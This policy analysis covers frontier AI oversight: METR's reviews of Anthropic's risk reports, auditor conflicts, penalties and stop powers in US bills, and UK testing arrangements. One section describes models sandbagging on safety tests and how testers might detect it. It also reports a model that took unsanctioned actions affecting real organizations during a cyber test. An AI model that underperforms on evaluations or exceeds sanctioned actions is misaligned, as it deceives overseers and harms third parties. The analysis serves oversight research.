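The access that the FRONTIER Act gives an IVO looks like AAL-2 on this scale. Yet the IVO's lead assessor would have to certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. If the company has hidden something well, only an AAL-4 audit could support that certification. In practice, the certification would mean that the assessor knows of no error, and the bill punishes only knowing misrepresentation.

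### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best public example of an outside check concerns misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A reviewer of weapons tests would face much the same problems of access and evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. The argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across many situations, and that monitoring and other safeguards should limit much of the remaining harm. The report also lists ways this argument could fail, including that the models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. It includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

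Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This kind of assurance weakens as models become more capable, even if nothing else goes wrong.

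They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. A company can be right that a risk is low even if its methods would not reveal a high one, and it could then reach the same reassuring conclusion about a dangerous model in its next report.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Examples that were missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

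Anthropic has given METR more access over the year. For a March review of possible sabotage by an earlier model, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

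The first results of the deeper access came out on November 5 in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, a disagreement that would matter under a law. METR could publish this disagreement but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

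Readers cannot easily judge who is right. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Both organizations were also very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

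Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up its research would be useful to rivals. The FRONTIER Act would probably allow similar redactions as trade secrets, so the public might learn no more than it does now. But the Under Secretary would have the legal authority to read the full report and decide whether a redaction went too far.

### Few assessors, and companies that pay them

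Khan doubts that enough qualified auditors exist for the audits OpenAI proposed. Only a few names come up. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of risks from internal AI agents that METR ran at four companies at once. Using one evaluator for several companies makes their results easier to compare, but a blind spot at METR would then affect all of them.

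People also often move between the few organizations with the relevant expertise. Of those who wrote or advised on Carnegie's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues), one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports. None of these moves is improper, but assessors who may later want a job at a company have a reason to judge it leniently.

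The more familiar conflict of interest is financial. An IVO with two clients of equal size loses half its income if one leaves, which gives it a reason to be lenient. The threat of losing its license discourages leniency, but clients can leave at any time and revocations will be rare. Khan mentions the standard remedies of rotating auditors and having someone other than the company select them. Brundage and colleagues add public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and a waiting period before people move between auditor and developer.

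The simplest fix would be for developers to pay a fee to the regulator, which would then choose and pay the assessor. The FRONTIER Act already has the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of registration. Extending those fees to assessments would be a small change to the text and would remove most of the assessor's incentive to please the developer.

Social ties are harder to regulate. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's conditions bar its evaluators from holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally, but do not cover friendships. Still, METR said publicly twice in 2026 that Anthropic's evidence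 was inadequate, so these ties have not made it uncritical, and its lack of authority seems a bigger weakness.

Having government staff do the assessments could avoid much of the conflict over pay. Khan points out that licensing private assessors makes sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could also start sooner and would be closer to the classified knowledge that chemical and nuclear tests need.

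The budget looks manageable. Khan puts the funding implied for CAISI in an earlier House draft at roughly $100 million a year. If half of that went on evaluators at an illustrative $500,000 each, it would pay for 100 people, or 20 per developer, compared with METR's six at Anthropic. Finding them would be harder, because the best candidates have worked at the companies, which pay more than the government. CAISI would therefore face the same movement of staff between evaluator and developer, and would need rules on recusal.

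Officials also have conflicts of interest. The administration that would employ them ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, during a dispute about military uses. A company in such a dispute might reasonably wonder whether a bad test result was due to its model or to politics. A mixed system would reduce this risk. Government staff could run the classified tests, while licensed assessors whom the regulator assigns and pays could examine the company's own tests and practices. Any disagreement between the two would be on record.

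### Methods that do not exist yet

More auditors would not help much without reliable evaluation methods. Khan argues that there are no agreed methods even for cyber and CBRN capabilities, and that the gaps are worse for loss of control and for AI that improves itself. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods with the companies. Khan accepts that the companies have knowledge CAISI needs, but wants the methods to be published, outsiders to validate them, and the government to have the final say.

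Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science on loss of control does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardized claims about that risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. They do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

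This creates a dilemma in the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules. The Under Secretary must find that every element of an applicant's plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the applicant assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Under a strict reading, no current method could support that finding for loss of control. If nobody got a license, developers would never have to retain an IVO, because that duty begins one year after the first license is issued. A lenient reading would allow the duty to take effect but give federal approval to methods that may not work.

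One solution would be to license organizations for particular dangers. An organization could qualify now to assess biological testing, where methods exist but are imperfect, and apply for loss of control once it has a credible way to assess it. This would fit the structure of the bill, which already allows expert panels on specific risks to advise on licenses.

An audit can also be useful before the science is settled. An outsider can check whether the company ran the tests it described, left out bad results or gave the model enough time to show what it could do. METR found the miscounted survey answer without any new theory of AI risk. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. If two auditors can repeat a test and get the same result, people can at least move on to debating what the result means.

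### Models that behave differently under test

All four arrangements depend on the model performing as well as it can. A model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic lists sandbagging as a threat in its August risk report and thinks its safeguards would probably limit the harm.

A model that did this in a weapons test would look safer than it is, whoever ran the test, so even an honest developer could publish a wrong result.

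Testers can look for the problem by giving the model similar tasks with different descriptions. Suppose a model completes 16% of the graded items when the tester presents them as routine work, but only 10% when they are presented as a safety test. By the sample-size formula used earlier for biology trials, the tester needs about 490 graded items under each description to tell those rates apart reliably, which is more than the whole Virology Capabilities Test contains. The tester needs fewer if the model attempts the same items under both descriptions. The tester also has to guess which descriptions affect the model.

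A model can also do more than the tester intended. In a cybersecurity exercise that the UK's AISI ran in 2026, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had turned on internet access, as was then standard, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default. A law that requires tests without safeguards should therefore set containment rules for government testers as well as companies.

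The law can also help testers spot a poor effort by requiring developers to give them earlier versions of the model, training records and access to its internal workings. If a new model scores well below its predecessor and nobody can explain why, the test should count as inconclusive. Under the burden of proof proposed earlier for safeguards, the developer would then have to protect the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

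## Enforcing the rules in the United States

No federal statute yet requires frontier developers to test their models or publish safety frameworks. The binding rules are state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The federal government has still delayed one company's release through a request and taken another's models off the market through export controls.

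### Fines under the state laws

Under SB 53, the California attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document or report an incident, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or departs from its own safety framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish transparency reports but faces no fine under the Act if it doesn't.

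Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, to oversee large developers.

California's attorney general would probably learn of a violation from incident reports, the companies' own publications or employees, who can sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. None of these would reliably show that a company had skipped a test it promised in its framework. The annual audits required by Illinois's law could, but they don't start until 2028.

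### Whether the fines deter

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, or about 18 hours' worth. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day, so the same fine would equal 16 minutes of its revenue.

A company that cared only about money would break a rule whenever

gain from the violation > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

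Suppose a company with Anthropic's revenue skips a required test to release a model two weeks early, and the model raises the company's revenue by 5%. The company gains $4.5 million a day, or $63 million over the two weeks. A $1 million fine would not deter the company even if the fine were certain. If the chance of a penalty were 50%, the fine would have to exceed $126 million to deter it.

The FRONTIER Act, in the July text of the House of Representatives bill, would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. Two weeks would then cost up to $14 million, still much less than the gain. The maximum fine for a full year, $365 million, would be heaviest relative to revenue for the companies least likely to be at the frontier. It would be 73% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million line, and 1.1% for Anthropic at its revenue pace in the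 first half of 2026.

A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says this is high enough to hurt even the largest companies. That seems doubtful at 2026 revenues, unless a court goes well above the minimum. A fine based on a percentage of revenue would work better. The EU's maximum of 3% would be almost $1 billion for Anthropic, based on its annualized 2026 revenue.

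Companies also care about their reputations and government contracts, so these sums understate how much a violation would hurt them. Under the July text, the US attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction. A company that ignored one would be in contempt of court, which its executives would probably fear more than the fine.

Some of the July bill's penalties have gaps. A large developer that operated a frontier model without registering would face a specific fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. For very large developers, the list of clauses that carry a fine includes one that a developer can't violate, because it only lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports. The list omits the next clause, which requires companies to keep assessment records for five years. This looks like a one-letter error, but as written, a company could destroy those records without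 a fine under that part of the bill.

State attorneys general who opted in could also bring cases, but once the US attorney general sued, no state could start a case over the same violation, and any existing state case would be paused. A paused case could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore file a weak case and settle it for a small sum. A better rule would let the states object to a settlement before a judge approved it.

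Liability for harm avoids the problem of a fixed fine because the amount grows with the damage. Khan argues that liability would give the other duties in OpenAI's federal blueprint real consequences, but that the blueprint states it only as a principle. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That could work well if a model breaks into another company's systems, but it works less well if a weapon built with a model's help kills thousands of people, because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns and victims might struggle to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model.

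### The informal federal system

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan write in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it calls on developers to voluntarily submit their models for a 30-day review. Much of the rest concerns the government's own defenses. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the order tells CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to issue binding directives to other agencies and sets up a clearinghouse that companies can choose to join.

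The section on reviews rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos model and to Fable, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the public lost access to both models as a result. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export, which probably explains why the controls also cut off Americans.

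On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 as a limited preview to a small group of partners and would tell the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release.

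The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute. The administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else may have it. No published rule limits those decisions, so a president could favor a company he had invested in or punish one that had criticized him. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department when the administration imposed the export controls.

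However, the order itself creates no licensing requirement, and OpenAI agreed to a delay that lasted 12 days. The government used an existing law against Anthropic, whose models had alarming hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

But OpenAI made its choice two weeks after watching a competitor lose its most important products, so it is hard to call that choice voluntary. Hashim and colleagues seem to share this hesitation, since they describe a licensing bill now in the Senate as formalizing the administration's current approach.

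But the public evidence covers only two companies over about a month. The framework that followed in August is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much pressure it puts on other companies.

As enforcement, the June action was fast and forceful, and it required little of the government. Anthropic had few ways to contest it. Congress exempted most decisions under the main export control statute from the usual court review of agency action, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

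### Stop powers in the federal bills

The July FRONTIER Act contains most of those protections. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the text defines as one that is present or impending. Under the procedure summarized by Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing and then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C.

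An order could be narrow, blocking only one group of users or applying only while a particular safeguard was missing. It would also cover versions that the developer made by training the model further, so a company couldn't avoid the order by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. If a company earns $90 million a day, any model that brings in more than 11% of its revenue earns more than the maximum penalty. Willful violations would also be a crime, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

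This procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It would have prevented the government from imposing export controls on those grounds in June. An administration could still get around this limit by citing a different reason, such as foreign policy.

Three newer proposals were under consideration by early December. All would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Hashim and colleagues.

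| Bill | Who assesses the models | Power to stop a model | Stronger state laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed private assessors | Emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk | Displaced within the bill's subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Private assessors | Government can block dangerous models | Survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt | Survive |
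| MONITOR Act | Private assessors | No release without government approval | Survive |

The main difference is what happens if the government doesn't act. MONITOR, Senator Adam Schiff's bill, would keep a model off the market until the government acts, so an understaffed regulator would delay harmless releases. With an emergency power like the July FRONTIER Act's, companies could release models unless the government stepped in, and an understaffed regulator might miss a dangerous one. SAFE is a middle option because its evaluators would already be testing a model before the company used it internally or released it. The government should then face fewer surprises, provided it can hire the evaluators.

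SAFE is also the only one of the three that would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The bill's sponsors describe its penalties and emergency powers in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

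The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power would start almost at once. If the bill became law in February 2027, those measures would start in August 2028. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would release about seven more versions of its leading model by then. The July FRONTIER Act is faster on paper, with minimum standards due in 180 days and most duties for large developers starting after a year.

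Other bills give the job to different departments. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would run the tests, including adversarial ones at least as strong as the attacks it expects. A company could not deploy a covered model without complying. The Energy Department includes the nuclear weapons agency, so it could run the classified nuclear test itself, while the Commerce Department would have to arrange that test with someone else. A July bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports.

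The idea of a federal veto over releases is older than all of these. Senator Mitt Romney's 2024 bill had a design close to MONITOR's.

### Anthropic's draft and other objections

Anthropic's leaked draft bill drew criticism from both sides. David Sacks thought it would cover far too many companies, while Shakeel Hashim argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

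Hashim's objection has some basis, even though the draft would have added rules where none exist. The federal government already has broad powers, as Anthropic found out in June, and states have their own laws. A statute that replaces these with a narrow procedure can leave officials with less power than before. The exclusivity clause in the July FRONTIER Act raises the same concern, but the exchange there seems fair because the government would get a clear power to act and the company would get a hearing. A bill that limited existing powers without providing a usable one in return would deserve Hashim's criticism.

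In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, the predecessor to the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the draft drew opposition from civil society groups and labor as well as industry. Businesses generally object that approval requirements favor companies that can afford lawyers and can wait for approval. This is a serious problem for licensing, but less so for bills whose heavier duties start at $1 billion or $10 billion of spending.

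All of these bills are harder to apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The Hawley-Blumenthal ban expressly covers open-source release. The July FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them, so an unaffiliated person who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

A developer of open models would therefore face a stricter test before release than a company that can switch its model off. The developer could fairly object to this, but the difference in risk justifies the difference in treatment. It could also object that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek would keep publishing models that Americans can download, and American regulators would have trouble collecting fines from those companies. This objection is stronger where an equally dangerous Chinese model is already available,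 but it doesn't help a developer whose open model would be the most dangerous one available.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Congress would have to move very quickly over a few weeks to pass any of these bills in its present form, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that lapse. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

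Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help the stronger bills get hearings and votes. The bills will still need Republican support, because most need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers. The July FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors and three Democratic ones. Obernolte, one of those Republicans, is not a formal sponsor of the November revision, though Trahan says they are still talking. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

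The most likely bargain would pair federal safety rules with an override of state laws. Companies and many Republicans want a single national rule, which the newer bills don't offer. A Senate draft in September combined an override with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A similar deal could return if the Democrats' bills stall.

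### Whether federal law should displace state law

Congress can displace state law by legislating on the same subject, which is called preemption. The House proposals on preemption changed substantially in six months. The June discussion draft had a three-year preemption clause covering state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but considered it worse than nothing as written because of its sweeping preemption.

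The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption clause to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws, protect minors and regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, but its summary describes the clause as barring "new" obligations, so one could argue that existing laws would survive. By December, none of the three leading bills would have displaced stronger state laws.

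The case for a single rule is strongest when state laws conflict, and at present they mostly don't. For example, a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents also meets California's 15-day deadline. California's SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. The burden on companies would grow if states began to require different tests, or if one state approved a safeguard that another rejected.

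Displacing state law also creates a risk that neither state nor federal rules would be enforced. A court might strike down the federal duties but leave the preemption clause standing, or an administration might decline to enforce them. Congress could reduce this risk by preempting state laws only while the federal rules are in force. State laws would then apply until the regulator had issued its standards and appointed assessors, and again if a court suspended the federal rules.

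### Constitutional challenges

A company that didn't want to report could argue that the law forces it to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer to state in his advertisements that clients might owe costs if they lost. Governments can generally require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own services, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient test to a California law that made pregnancy centers post notices about state-funded services, including abortion, because the notices didn't concern the centers' own services and abortion is a controversial subject.

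The federal appeals court that covers California has gone further. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it ruled that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it objected to a law that made companies assess whether their products might expose children to harmful content. A developer could compare that requirement to a duty to assess whether its model's answers are dangerous.

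A requirement to report training compute looks safe under these cases, because the answer is a number about the company's own product and doesn't depend on anyone's politics. A requirement to report the result of a specified test is nearly as safe. A duty to give an opinion on catastrophic risk is more open to challenge, although the government's interest in preventing mass deaths is far stronger than its interest in having companies describe their content moderation. Lawmakers could lower the legal risk by asking for methods and results, and by having companies send sensitive assessments to a regulator instead of publishing them.

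Stop orders raise a different speech problem. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but said the government can regulate what code does. Whether a model's parameters count as speech is unsettled. A developer that wanted to publish them would have the best case that an order is a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. The government would answer that it was restricting a tool because of what it does. Temporary orders with written reasons and quick court review, like those in the July FRONTIER Act, should be easier to defend than an open-ended approval process.

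State laws face an additional challenge because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce. Courts have long inferred from this power that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were elsewhere. It rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects outside the state.

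That decision helps SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which treat local and outside developers alike. Both laws could still be challenged, because most of the justices kept a test that weighs a law's burden on commerce against its local benefits. A publication duty should pass that test fairly easily. A state ban on releasing a model nationwide would be much harder to defend, because a developer might be unable to comply in one state without withdrawing the model everywhere.

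Companies may also claim that a reporting law takes their trade secrets. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned safety data that pesticide makers gave the federal government. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the government could owe compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep secret. But a company had no such claim if it submitted data knowing that the government might disclose it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court described *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products and refused to extend it to raisins. The outcome of a claim against a reporting law would depend heavily on whether judges saw frontier models as hazardous products like pesticides.

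Public disclosure carries the most legal risk. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists. A developer's parameter count and training methods could be valuable in the same way. Legislators would avoid most of the problem by requiring developers to report this information to a regulator in confidence and specifying from the start what officials may publish.

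The bills have not treated inspections carefully enough. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. It held that a business must normally have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review such a demand before it is penalized for refusing. The Court recognized an exception for closely regulated industries, but had applied it only to liquor, guns, mining and junkyards. Frontier AI would probably not qualify while it has almost no regulation.

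This matters most for SAFE's embedded evaluators. Resident federal inspectors already work at nuclear power plants, but those plants are licensed, and their industry has been strictly regulated from the beginning. A simple fix would be to let a developer challenge a particular demand before a judge within a few days and require it to preserve the records in the meantime. Private assessors might raise the same issue, because the July FRONTIER Act would give them access by law and let the government see their findings.

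A regulator's standards will also face legal challenges. Until *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but must do so clearly. SAFE's express power to limit growth in capabilities would therefore be safer in court than a numerical threshold that a regulator derived from the July FRONTIER Act's "minimum requirements". Informal licensing is vulnerable for the same reason. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could claim power over a question of great economic and political importance. A company willing to sue could argue that export law gives no clear authority to approve AI releases within the United States.

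The administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those laws. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute. Congress has not passed a statute on frontier AI, so SB 53 has little federal law to conflict with.

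A federal approval system would create new conflicts even if the statute preserved state law. For example, a state could sue a developer for inadequate safeguards after the Commerce Department had approved its model under MONITOR. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue a drug company over a warning label that federal regulators had approved, because the company could have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law. A developer can usually strengthen its safeguards too, so federal approval would probably not protect it from such a suit unless Congress included that protection in the statute.

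## Enforcing the rules in the United Kingdom

The UK government can test a frontier model only if the developer agrees. AISI is part of a government department and no statute gives it powers of its own, so it can't order a company to hand over a model or a document, or to delay a release, whatever its tests find. Parliament could change this more easily than Congress could, because British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament and the government has a large majority in the House of Commons. Enforcing a new law would be harder, because almost all the companies the government would want to regulate are American.

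### Testing by agreement

AISI has achieved a good deal on these terms. It has more than 100 technical specialists, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But its access to models has never been secure. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley Park. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused. A year later, Google gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public.

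The most serious interruption came in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get the next models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The White House wanted American officials to review the models first, "because they're American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

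By October 11 the White House had reversed its position, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The next day the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government had been working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" for AISI. In his statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), he confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models and named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but no model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

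The interruption lasted only weeks, but Anthropic releases models so often that AISI missed a whole release. Ansari had pointed out in April that the UK's approach relies on companies continuing to take part and has no way to respond if they stop. In September the main issue was an objection from the companies' own government, rather than the companies' willingness to take part.

### A law promised since 2024

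In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and its list of bills did not include one on AI. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a law would follow in 2025, making the companies' voluntary commitments binding and giving the institute independence from ministers.

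No such bill appeared in 2025. In a January 2026 parliamentary debate recorded by Westminster Brief, one speaker complained that the government had "stalled" and left companies "in a state of flux", unsure whether to prepare for heavy regulation or none. In a letter to a Commons committee on September 23, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". By early December the government had still not published a draft frontier AI bill.

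Two parliamentary committees have said what they want from an AI bill. One of them, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a bill on September 14. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) reports that its chair, Alex Sobel, wants a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" and protections that cover the whole supply chain. The committee made 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and for organizations that use their systems, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). The full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), also examines testing by regulators before a system reaches the market. But it mainly covers discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, so a bill based on it might do little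 about weapons.

The business committee's report of November 18, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), is much closer to a frontier law. It lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Four of them correspond to powers that AISI lacks or duties that developers do not have:

- The government has no statutory power to get access to a model.
- Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
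- They don't have to report incidents.
- Nobody has the power to restrict or halt a deployment.

The committee also found that the UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable and has no independent verification of companies' safety claims. It suggests the UK may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside narrower rules for known risks. The lack of a duty to report a model's size is not among the ten gaps, although independent verification could cover a company's compute figures.

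Others have asked for parts of the same package. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, proposed a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Peers called for emergency shutdown powers in September, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

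The only published bill comes from a backbench peer, Lord Holmes, who first introduced it in 2023. His *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) describes an AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor systemic risks. Businesses that develop or use AI would have to let accredited outsiders audit them. The bill has no compute threshold and no test for weapons capabilities. Backbench bills also rarely become law without government support.

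### The clause in the cyber bill

The nearest thing to a binding power over frontier developers is an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect essential services such as energy, water and health care. The government tabled the amendment on October 19, 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from happening again, with a consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

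In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026), a critic, reads what seems to be the same amendment much more broadly. She says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalize those that refused. The two accounts are compatible if the clause is a wide enabling power and ministers intend to use only part of it.

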